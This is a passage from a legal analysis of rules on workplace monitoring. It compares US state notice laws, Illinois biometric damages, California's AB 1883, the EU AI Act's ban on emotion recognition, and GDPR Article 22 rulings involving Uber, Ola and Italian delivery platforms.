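| State | What the employer must do | Who can enforce | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Post the types of monitoring and, since October 2026, the locations | Labor commissioner | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
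| Delaware | Give notice daily, or once with an acknowledgement | No agency named; any competent court can hear a claim | $100 per violation |
| New York | Notify new hires, obtain an acknowledgement and post a notice | Attorney general | Up to $500, then $1,000, then $3,000 |
| Illinois | Explain the collection of biometric data and obtain a written release | The worker | $1,000 or $5,000 per person |
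| California | Give notice and keep monitoring necessary and proportionate | Attorney general and privacy agency | Up to $2,663, or $7,988 if intentional, per violation |

Connecticut has had its notice law since 1998. The Connecticut Department of Labor's sample form, *Notice to the Employees*, shows how little the original version required. The form is a checklist with entries such as "Telephone", "Computer" and "Camera (including hidden cameras)". An employer could tick "Computer" whether it recorded logins or used software to score every message, and workers could not tell which from the notice.

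The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) added a requirement that employers name specific locations and post the notice there. Employers must also give new hires a plain-language statement of the misconduct that employers may monitor without notice. The version a committee approved in March exempted only airports from naming locations. The final Act also exempts employers with reasonable grounds to monitor for security and employee safety, an exemption that could cover a large share of workplace cameras.

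The amendment improves notice of cameras more than notice of software, because naming a room tells workers where a camera is, but a message scanner has no comparable location. The definition covers only information collected "on an employer's premises", so it is unclear whether it covers people working from home. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) suggests that employers may nevertheless need to review their notices if they use AI transcription tools, chatbots or performance-management platforms.

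Connecticut employers may monitor employees without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, as long as they give notice. They don't have to give notice if they have reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, violating someone's legal rights or creating a hostile workplace. In Germany, by contrast, the most intrusive monitoring methods generally require suspicion.

Delaware lets employers either give notice each day an employee uses company email or internet, or give notice once and have the employee acknowledge it. A daily notice is harder to forget than a form signed years ago, but most people would probably stop reading it within a week. The $100 penalty for a violation is low by the state's own standards. The same chapter of the Delaware Code, *Employment Practices*, sets a minimum penalty of $1,000 for denying someone a meal break.

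The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2021) added section 52-c to the Civil Rights Law. Since May 2022, the section has required private employers that monitor telephone calls, email or internet use to notify employees in writing when hiring them. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson's *New Amendment to New York Civil Rights Law* points out that this wording may not cover existing employees, although the employer must also post the notice where monitored employees can see it.

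Section 52-c requires employers to notify employees that any and all of their calls, emails and internet use may be subject to monitoring "at any and all times and by any lawful means". Employers don't have to mention what they collect, how long they keep the data or whether they use it for discipline, so a firm that checks its server logs twice a year can give the same notice as one that scores every employee every day.

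Ontario and the Australian state of New South Wales require more than the three American notice laws. In Ontario, employers with at least 25 employees must have a written policy describing how and when they monitor employees and what they may use the information for. Baker McKenzie notes that the requirement covers badge data and Wi-Fi connections used to check office attendance, but creates no new privacy rights. An Ontario employer can therefore monitor as much as it wants if it discloses the monitoring. The New South Wales Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 normally requires 14 days' written notice, and forbids covert surveillance unless a magistrate authorises it to find out whether employees are doing something unlawful at work. None of the American notice laws requires an employer to get outside approval for covert surveillance.

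### Who has paid under the notice laws

Connecticut's labour department has collected no penalties under its monitoring law in the last few years, according to the fiscal note for the state's 2026 bill. Employers may be complying, since putting up a poster is cheap, but the department would also collect no penalties if nobody checked for compliance. The amendment left the penalties unchanged.

Two web searches, one for enforcement by the attorney general and one for court rulings on section 52-c, found no New York cases. The searches did not cover the attorney general's press releases or news reports, so an unpublicised or briefly reported settlement could exist.

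The maximum penalty in New York depends on what counts as an offence, which section 52-c does not define. According to a lawyers' note on JD Supra, the fines apply per employee. On that reading, a firm that had hired 1,000 people without notifying them could owe almost $3 million. If the firm's failure to set up a notice procedure counts as a single offence, the maximum is $500.

New York workers cannot sue under section 52-c, which gives them no private right of action. General privacy law does not help them much. In *Clark v. Elam Sand & Gravel, Inc* (2004), a trial judge of the New York Supreme Court considered whether an employer owed its staff a duty to provide privacy at work and found that "there simply is no such right in New York". The legislature has made an exception for restrooms and changing rooms. Under the New York Labor Law's *Employee Privacy Protection* (2018), an employee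 filmed there can sue for damages, and the employer may not use the recording for any purpose. Section 52-c contains neither provision.

### A webcam lawsuit in New Jersey

Notice also does not give a worker the right to refuse. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions in New Jersey since 2018. She alleges that the company told her in August 2026 that it would use a tool called Sentinel AI to photograph her through her webcam roughly every three minutes, or about 160 times a day.

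She objected that the stress could trigger her lupus, and her doctor asked the company to photograph her less often. According to the lawsuit, Sutherland told her to accept the monitoring, make a six-hour round trip to the office every day, or lose her job, and dismissed her on 8 September. No court had ruled on her allegations when the report appeared in October.

Her lawyers accuse the company of failing to accommodate a disability, as New Jersey's discrimination law requires. Even if that claim succeeds, it may do little for a healthy colleague who dislikes the camera just as much. The employer would have to adjust the monitoring for someone whose illness it aggravates, but would not have to justify photographing any employee 160 times a day.

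### Damages without proof of harm in Illinois

In Illinois, an employer needs a worker's written release before using software that measures the geometry of her face. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 sets this rule, which also covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and hand scans. The employer must state in writing what it collects, why, and for how long, and must publish a schedule for destroying the data. Workers can sue an employer that never asked for a release, but the Act does not solve the problem of pressured consent, because an employer can make signing a condition of employment.

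The Act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case about a theme park's season passes, that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Employers had often installed fingerprint time clocks without obtaining releases, so every worker who used one of those clocks had an easily proved claim that lawyers could combine with others in a class action.

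Two rulings in February 2023 greatly increased the damages employers could owe. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, which concerned a fingerprint time clock, the Illinois Supreme Court gave workers five years to sue. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, it held that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had required employees to scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use its computers. It estimated that damages for about 9,500 people could exceed $17 billion. Someone who scanned a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, for five years would have 5,000 claims worth at least $5 million.

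The judges suggested that the legislature review the issue, and it amended the Act in August 2024. An employer that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits only one violation. The worker with 5,000 scans can recover $1,000, or $5,000 if the employer acted intentionally or recklessly.

Lawyers then argued over whether the amendment applied to pending lawsuits. Federal trial courts had unanimously held that it did not, according to SGR's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the region reversed three of those decisions in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.*, reasoning that the amendment changed only the remedy, not employers' duties. Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* notes that the workers in all three cases were suing their employers. Illinois state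 courts do not have to follow the ruling because it interprets state law.

*Clay* may also move cases out of federal court. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* warns that judges may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction, which in many of these suits depends on how much money is at stake. A class action usually needs more than $5 million in dispute, which at $1,000 per worker requires more than 5,000 workers.

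Violating the Act can still be expensive. In 2022 a federal jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated it 45,600 times, once for each truck driver whose fingerprints it had scanned at its rail yards, and the court awarded $228 million. The amendment would not have reduced this award, which already counted one violation per driver. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

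The Illinois Act does not limit monitoring that involves no biometric data, such as recording every keystroke, ranking staff or scanning their messages for anger. A firm can also avoid liability for a biometric time clock by adding one form to its hiring papers, and then keep using the clock as before.

### California's test of necessity

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023. It covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $26 million. Like the GDPR, it requires monitoring to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, so a California employer cannot make an excessive system lawful just by disclosing it.

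The Act also covers some data that Illinois leaves out. It treats keystroke patterns and rhythms as biometric information, according to *Employee Privacy In 2026* (Meer, 2025). Employees can ask to see the specific information a business has collected about them, and to have it deleted, subject to exemptions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these rights in *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), its analysis of AB 1883, a bill to ban certain inferences about workers. An employee could use the right to see her information to ask for her risk score.

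Employees also have a right to limit how a business uses sensitive information to infer their characteristics. Baker McKenzie considers it generally unworkable to let staff opt out. It recommends that employers instead document why an inference is reasonably necessary, in an assessment directed by their legal department. An employer may then claim that the assessment is confidential legal advice, so the workers it concerns might never see the reasoning.

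Since 1 January 2026, employers have also had to assess the risks of activities such as processing the content of personal emails or using software to infer performance at work. They have until the end of 2027 to assess systems that were running before 2026. The assessments are meant to lead employers to abandon activities whose risks are too great, but employers weigh the risks themselves, as they do in a GDPR impact assessment. California adds a requirement to send a summary to the state privacy agency, which can ask for the full assessment. The first summaries are due in April 2028.

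Rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply when software fully or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions such as promotion or dismissal. The employer must notify workers beforehand and explain on request how the software reached its result. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person with authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply if a manager understands the score, examines other evidence and can reject the software's recommendation. This exemption is reasonable when the manager does all this, but it also gives employers a reason to document a full review when the manager has not done one.

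Workers cannot sue under the Act over disproportionate monitoring, because its private right of action covers only certain data breaches. They depend on the attorney general and the privacy agency to enforce it, and both must also oversee how businesses treat their customers. California's constitution and its wiretap law offer separate grounds for a lawsuit, and the latter lets people claim $5,000 per violation. An employer that records confidential calls with only its own staff's consent faces more legal risk in California than under federal law.

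### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Some of these rules depend on whether the federal government lets states regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states and called for a proposed federal statute that would override conflicting state laws.

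Employers have to keep complying with state law unless Congress validly overrides it or a court blocks it, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Laws written specifically for AI, such as Colorado's, are the most vulnerable to federal challenge, and California's rules on automated decisions could face a similar challenge. The notice statutes of Connecticut, Delaware and New York are less vulnerable because they do not mention AI. They apply to tape recorders as well as machine-learning classifiers, so a federal law aimed only at AI regulation might not affect them.

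### Scoring messages in New York

If the firm in the message-scoring example were in New York, it would have to notify its new hires, collect their acknowledgements and post the notice before scanning anyone's email. The prescribed wording would be enough, so the firm would not have to disclose that software produces a score, that a demotion can trigger the scoring, or that angry messages can raise the score.

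The employer might argue that it owes no notice, because section 52-c exempts certain processes that protect computer systems. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reads this exemption as covering spam filters, firewalls and data loss prevention software, which blocks confidential material from leaving the network. The employer could try to describe a leak-risk score as data loss prevention.

To qualify for the exemption, a process must be designed to manage the type or volume of email, voicemail or internet use, must not target a particular individual, and must have the sole purpose of maintaining or protecting the computer system. A filter that blocks attachments containing customer records plausibly qualifies. The message scorer evaluates people and does not manage the flow of email, so it probably fails the first condition. The firm could argue that scanning everyone targets nobody, but that argument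 fails once an analyst opens one employee's messages after an alert. If managers use the score to discipline that employee, protecting the system is no longer the sole purpose.

If the firm gave no notice and dismissed the demoted employee because of her score, section 52-c would not help her get her job back. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and it does not prevent the firm from relying on the messages. *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would restrict electronic monitoring itself as well as require employers to announce it.

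The federal Wiretap Act gives the firm a stronger reason to collect signatures than the New York fine does. The acknowledgement that section 52-c requires is also the firm's best proof that employees consented to interception. Without it, the firm would have to rely on implied consent, on the exception for ordinary business equipment, or on the argument that it read only stored copies. If all three failed, the dismissed employee could claim $10,000 in federal damages, and so could every colleague whose messages the software had intercepted. With her signature on file, the firm could scan all her work messages with little legal risk under either statute.

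## Bans on inferring emotions and other forbidden uses

Neither consent nor a good business reason can authorise a use that lawmakers have banned outright, although signed consent can allow an American employer to read its staff's messages. Anyone relying on a ban has to show only that the monitoring meets the legal definition, which is usually easier than showing that it was excessive. Disputes about bans are therefore mostly about definitions, and software that falls just outside a definition is subject only to the ordinary rules.

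### The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes stricter rules on AI systems that pose greater risks, and Article 5 prohibits some practices altogether. Article 5(1)(f) bans using AI to "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, it covers companies that sell such systems as well as employers that use them, and applies from recruitment to dismissal.

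The European Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after they took effect. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the guidelines interpret the main terms broadly. The workplace includes any physical or virtual space where people work. Attitudes count as emotions, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by renaming what its product detects. Pain and fatigue do not count because they are physical states. Software may also detect a frown or a raised voice, as long as it does not use them to infer an emotion.

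A call-centre tool that tells an employee she sounds irritable would therefore be illegal in the EU. The employer could still use it to analyse customers' voices, because the ban protects workers and students, but under the guidelines, the employer should have safeguards to prevent the system from tracking employees too.

According to the Act's preamble, the main reasons for the ban are that the systems are unreliable and may work worse for some groups than for others, and that workers are in a weak position to resist them.

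### Why typing rhythm counts and words do not

Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes that condition from another article, which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data is data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

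Under the guidelines, facial expressions, voice, posture and keystroke patterns can supply biometric data, but the content of written text cannot. As an example of text analysis, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) cites the guidelines' case of software that analyses the tone of an article. An employer is therefore prohibited from using a keylogger to infer that an employee is angry from the rhythm of her typing, but not from the words she typed.

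This distinction has some merit, because people choose their words more deliberately than their facial expressions. A ban on analysing text could also prohibit filters that flag threatening emails or programs that suggest politer wording. But the reasons for the ban apply to text too. Software can misread sarcasm or dialect just as it can misread a face, and the employee depends on her employer in either case.

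The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and the final interpretation of the Act belongs to the CJEU, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). A worker could argue that Article 5 covers every inference of emotion at work, since it contains no biometric condition. To accept this, the CJEU would have to reject the link between Article 5 and the Act's own definition of emotion recognition, so employers have good reason to expect the exclusion of text to survive.

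Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it probably does not, because Article 5 refers only to emotions. Freshfields, a law firm, reads paragraph 245 of the guidelines as extending the ban to intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority also takes the broader view. The answer would affect software that uses an employee's face on video calls to predict whether she is about to resign, but not a message scanner, because the biometric condition excludes text.

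It is also unclear how the ban applies to software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

### Exceptions, fines and enforcement

The Act exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, and the guidelines interpret both exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on it to protect property or prevent fraud. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the system is an approved medical device. General monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify, even if the employer wants to help workers. An employer relying on an exception must show an explicit need, limit the monitoring in time and scale, and use the data for nothing else.

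An employer that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. The highest fine under the GDPR is 4% of turnover. The ban took effect in February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines under the AI Act until six months later, in August.

The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis mentions no penalty under the ban. The enforcement case it discusses is from 2022, when Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under the GDPR for using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also held that the bank should have weighed employees' interests separately because of their subordinate position.

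The Budapest Bank case shows that a regulator could use the GDPR to stop emotion analysis by weighing interests before any ban existed. Under the ban, a regulator does not have to weigh interests, but the GDPR has the advantage of also covering data that is not biometric. The Hungarian authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, so a regulator could apply the same reasoning to an employer that looks for anger in emails.

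### The high-risk category

The AI Act classifies some systems that it does not prohibit as high-risk and allows them under certain conditions. These include AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to support decisions about promotion and dismissal, whether or not it uses biometric data. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile individuals, such as a system that scores each worker.

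The vendor must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so people can oversee it. The vendor must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This could be one of the most useful duties for workers and their representatives, since Microsoft's overview of its risk-scoring product gives no false positive rate.

The employer must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The employer must inform workers and their representatives before using the system. A worker can ask the employer to explain a decision that significantly affects her if the employer based it on the system's output. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

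These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline.

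Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the vendor states. A vendor might say that message scoring is meant to protect data, not to evaluate workers, though this would be hard to defend if the product ranks employees by their behaviour. Even if the system is classed as high-risk, the resulting duties mainly concern how vendors build the software and how employers supervise it, and do not require the employer to show that it needs to score anyone.

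### What California banned and what it dropped

California's ban is narrower than the EU's in some respects and broader in one relevant respect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) notes that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) contains the final text of the law, chapter 853 of California's 2026 statutes. The law forbids employers to use a surveillance tool with AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. A surveillance tool is anything that collects information such as employees' behaviour or communications by means other than a person watching directly. The ban appears to cover emotions inferred from text,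 because the definition includes communications and the ban is not limited to biometric data.

The version of 18 May would have banned much more, as the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for legislators, sets out.

| | Version of 18 May 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | No inferences with any surveillance tool | No inferences with a tool that uses AI |
| Neural data | No collection with any surveillance tool | No collection with a tool that uses AI |
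| Gait | No inferences from how someone walks | No separate rule |
| Facial recognition | No inferences for dismissal or discipline | No separate rule |
| Legally protected activity, such as organising | No inferences | No rule |
| Protected status, such as religion or disability | No inferences | No rule |
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Enforcement | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors, workers and their representatives | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

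The bill's author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, gave three examples of the technology he had in mind. Software used by the insurers MetLife and Humana analysed call-centre workers' voices and showed supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions about their tone. The supermarket chain Whole Foods had mapped stores it considered likely to unionise. The tool Perceptyx could supposedly produce a "union vulnerability index". The final law still covers the voice software if it infers employees' emotions, but not the predictions about unions.

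Another new law, SB 947, partly fills that gap. It forbids employers from punishing workers because an automated decision system predicts they will exercise their legal rights, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that makes such predictions but takes no action against a worker might not breach this rule.

Business groups argued that a blanket ban would prevent legitimate uses, such as detecting unsafe driving, studying workers' gait to organise a warehouse, or flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments feared that the bill would cover ordinary badges, GPS trackers and programs such as Teams and Slack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought its April amendments had largely dealt with this, because employers could keep the tools and would lose only certain uses.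 The local governments had a reasonable concern about protected activity, since an ordinary calendar can reveal a union meeting. But the legislature could have limited the rule on protected activity to deliberate searches for organisers, and it removed the rule altogether.

A smaller change in wording may also matter. An earlier version of the bill banned AI tools "capable of" inferring emotions, which resembled the German test for codetermination. The final law covers only tools that an employer uses for that purpose. An employer can therefore own software with an emotion feature, and an investigator has to establish whether anyone switched it on.

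The other change concerns safety tools, which the May version allowed only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. The final law states that it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Barnes & Thornburg reads this as allowing tools for safety or any other purpose if the ban does not cover them. An employer could read it as allowing any safety tool, including one that infers anger to predict violence. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, but it makes the sentence almost redundant, so the employer's reading is not absurd.

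The law also exempts certain aviation, defence and space work where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a federal contract.

Newsom signed AB 1331 on the same day. It generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The legislature also narrowed this bill before passing it. The California Legislature's 2025 analysis, *AB 1331*, describes a version that would have limited surveillance tools throughout the workplace.

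### Whether workers can sue under AB 1883

Accounts conflict on whether employees could sue under AB 1883. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) reported that the bill let them sue. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)* reported that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee had removed their private right of action. Both organisations opposed the bill.

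The final text supports the hospital association. The May version had a subsection that let workers or their unions sue for damages. The final text drops it and gives enforcement powers only to the Labor Commissioner, who heads the state's labour standards agency, and to public prosecutors.

Courts will probably not restore employees' right to sue, since the legislature deliberately deleted it. The clause on penalties still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, wording left over from the old provision. An employee's lawyer could argue that this wording would be pointless if she could not go to court. But the clause also allows for a penalty paid to the employee, which could happen in a case the commissioner brings.

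Workers may be able to enforce AB 1883 indirectly. California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many Labor Code penalties, with most of the money going to the state. AB 1883 is part of the Labor Code and does not exclude such suits, but no court has yet decided whether they are possible.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the law does not define a violation. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the total could grow quickly if courts count each employee, use or incident. Suppose a firm scans 1,000 employees' messages for anger on 250 working days. It would owe at most $500 if the whole system is one violation, $500,000 if each employee is one, and $125 million if each employee is a new violation every day. Illinois had a similar dispute over fingerprint scans until its legislature settled it. In a lawsuit, the commissioner or a prosecutor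 can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

Large penalties are unlikely unless somebody makes enforcement a priority. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the May version, the commissioner mainly enforces wage and hour laws, and enforcing the bill could cost the office millions of dollars. The state's Department of Justice did not expect to bring cases. The legislature later changed the text so that the commissioner "may" enforce the law instead of "shall". City and county prosecutors can also act, but they have many other laws to enforce.

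### The polygraph act of 1988

An older American law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, gives workers stronger rights against lie detectors. It bars most private employers from requesting or requiring a test, or using its results. The law covers polygraphs, which record signs such as breathing and pulse, as well as voice stress analysers and similar devices that employers use to judge someone's honesty. An employer may not dismiss a worker for refusing a test. Workers can sue for reinstatement and lost pay, and they cannot sign these rights away when they are hired.

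The act makes an exception for investigations of losses such as theft or sabotage. An employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if she had access to the property and it reasonably suspects her, but it must first explain its suspicion in writing. Even then, it needs other evidence before it can dismiss her over the result or a refusal. Like the German rule on keyloggers, the exception requires a concrete suspicion before an employer uses the most intrusive method. The act also exempts government employers and some private ones, such as certain security companies.

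Like risk scoring, polygraph screening of a whole workforce would flag mostly innocent people. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated that if ten of 10,000 employees were spies, a fairly accurate test set to catch eight of them would also fail almost 1,600 innocent employees.

Under the Labor Department's rules for the polygraph act, written honesty tests are not lie detectors, even when a machine scores them. Employers could therefore keep asking applicants on paper whether they had ever stolen anything. Software that analyses a face or voice for signs of dishonesty looks more like the devices the act covers. In 2024, a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim against the pharmacy chain CVS under the state's lie detector law, over software that had analysed a recorded video interview. The ruling did not decide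 whether the software was a lie detector.

### A score of intent drawn from text

Under the Commission's reading, the EU's ban on emotion recognition does not cover the message-scoring example, even if the software labels the demoted employee's complaint about her manager as angry. The ban would apply if the software also used her typing rhythm to detect anger. The firm could not then use the safety exception, because it wants to protect its data, not anyone's life or health.

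Another ban, in Article 5(1)(d), sounds closer to risk scoring. It prohibits using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. A leak can be a crime, for instance if it involves stealing trade secrets. However, the European Commission's guidelines indicate that the ban covers private companies only in some circumstances and does not extend to administrative offences. Predicting that someone will break company policy is even further from predicting a crime.

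The same ban also exempts AI that helps a person assess verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. If an analyst investigates the copied folder as suspected theft of trade secrets, the copying would help take the case outside the ban. A score based only on the demotion and the angry message would have no such fact behind it, but the ban would still apply to the firm only if it were among the private companies covered.

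The American polygraph act probably does not apply either, because the software analyses written words and predicts what the employee might do, without testing whether she has told the truth.

California's AB 1883 is the most likely to apply. A risk of leaking data is not an emotional state, so the final score alone does not breach the ban on inferring emotional states. But Microsoft's message scanner checks for "emotional outbursts" as a step in producing that score. If its AI classifies the demoted employee's message as an outburst, it has arguably inferred her emotional state, regardless of what the firm does with the result.

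The firm could reply that the classifier recognises a type of language and draws no conclusion about how the writer feels. That distinction is thin, since the category has "emotional" in its name. The firm could also use a fixed list of angry words, which may not count as AI under the law's definition, or turn the classifier off and rely on file transfers. If it turned the classifier off, the ban would have succeeded in removing the most objectionable part of the system.

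Reliance on emotion would be harder to detect if a vendor trained a model to estimate the probability of leaking directly from messages, with no intermediate category for anger. If angry people in the training data leaked more often, the demoted employee's wording could still raise her score, but her emotions would not appear in any setting or report. An investigator would have to test the model with calm and angry versions of the same message. Even a clear difference in scores would show only that the model responds to angry language, and the vendor could deny that this amounts to inferring an emotional state.

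## Rules on decisions based on monitoring data

Lawmakers can regulate what managers do with a worker's score even if nobody can prove what raised it. These rules usually allow the monitoring to continue but require a person to take part in the decision, so most disputes are about how much that person has to do.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal has legal effects because it ends a contract. Losing shifts or a bonus will often be significant enough, while a reminder to take a training course will not.

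A decision can count as solely automated even if a manager signs it. Under WP29's guidance, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. A manager who routinely approves whatever the software recommends does not meet that standard.

Under Article 22's three exceptions, an employer may automate a decision if it is necessary for the employer's contract with the worker, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Consent is rarely valid at work, and necessity is hard to show when a manager could make the decision instead. An employer that relies on contract or consent must also let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Breaches are subject to the GDPR's higher maximum fine.

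Article 22 also affects how much a worker can find out. Under Article 15, a person subject to a decision covered by Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the CJEU held that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. If a manager really made the decision, the worker can still ask for her data, but she has a weaker claim to an explanation of the software.

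### When a score counts as a decision

A December 2023 CJEU ruling on consumer credit (C-634/21) made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company and leaving the last step to a manager. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

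The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

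The ruling fits employment fairly well, since dismissal ends a contract. It fits less well when one firm both calculates the score and acts on it, because the Court wanted to close a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. An employee could still use the Court's reasoning to argue that her score amounts to the decision if managers nearly always follow it. The Court did not define how "strongly" a decision must draw on the score. A bank that rejects almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, but a manager who treats the score as one of five considerations may not.

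### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes four drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The court examined Uber's claim that specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this claim in 2021.

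The appeal court rejected Uber's review of three of the four drivers' cases as little more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not heard those drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

The burden of proof was crucial because the drivers had no way of knowing what happened in Kraków. They would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the reviewers simply approved the flags.

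The court ordered Uber to explain the three decisions. In a related case, it largely upheld the claims of six Uber drivers who had asked for their data and for information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Ola had to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles to allocate work. Of the systems in these cases, Ola's fraud score most resembles a leak-risk score, because it estimated how likely a driver was to cheat and could affect the driver's work before anyone had proved any cheating.

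An explanation does not by itself restore a driver's account or income, and it can be slow to arrive. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not fully complied with an order to provide explanations and owed €584,000 in penalties.

### Deliveroo and Foodinho in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against delivery platforms without waiting for riders to sue. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, €2.6 million, and in July it fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. Both companies used software to offer riders working hours and assign orders. Deliveroo also recorded each rider's location every 12 seconds and kept the data for six months.

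The Garante found that neither company had properly told riders how its system worked or adequately checked that the results were accurate and fair. Foodinho's system ranked riders partly on customer ratings and on how they responded to orders, and riders with a low ranking could lose work. The company gave them no effective way to have a person reconsider the result. The fines also covered breaches of other GDPR articles, such as those on data minimisation and impact assessments, so the penalty for breaching Article 22 alone cannot be inferred from them.

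In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, for €5 million. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After his death, the platform sent him a standard message that it had deactivated his account for breaching its terms. The Garante found that the company still lacked the required safeguards for automated decisions, which affected more than 35,000 riders, and had unlawfully used facial recognition to check their identities.

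Foodinho challenged its first fine, of €2.6 million, and a court in Milan annulled it as excessive. Italy's Court of Cassation reversed that ruling in September 2023 and sent the case back, because a judge who considers a fine too high can reduce it instead of annulling it. The second decision against Foodinho, three years after the first, suggests that the fine was not enough to make the company change its system.

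### The UK's new rule and the EU's proposal

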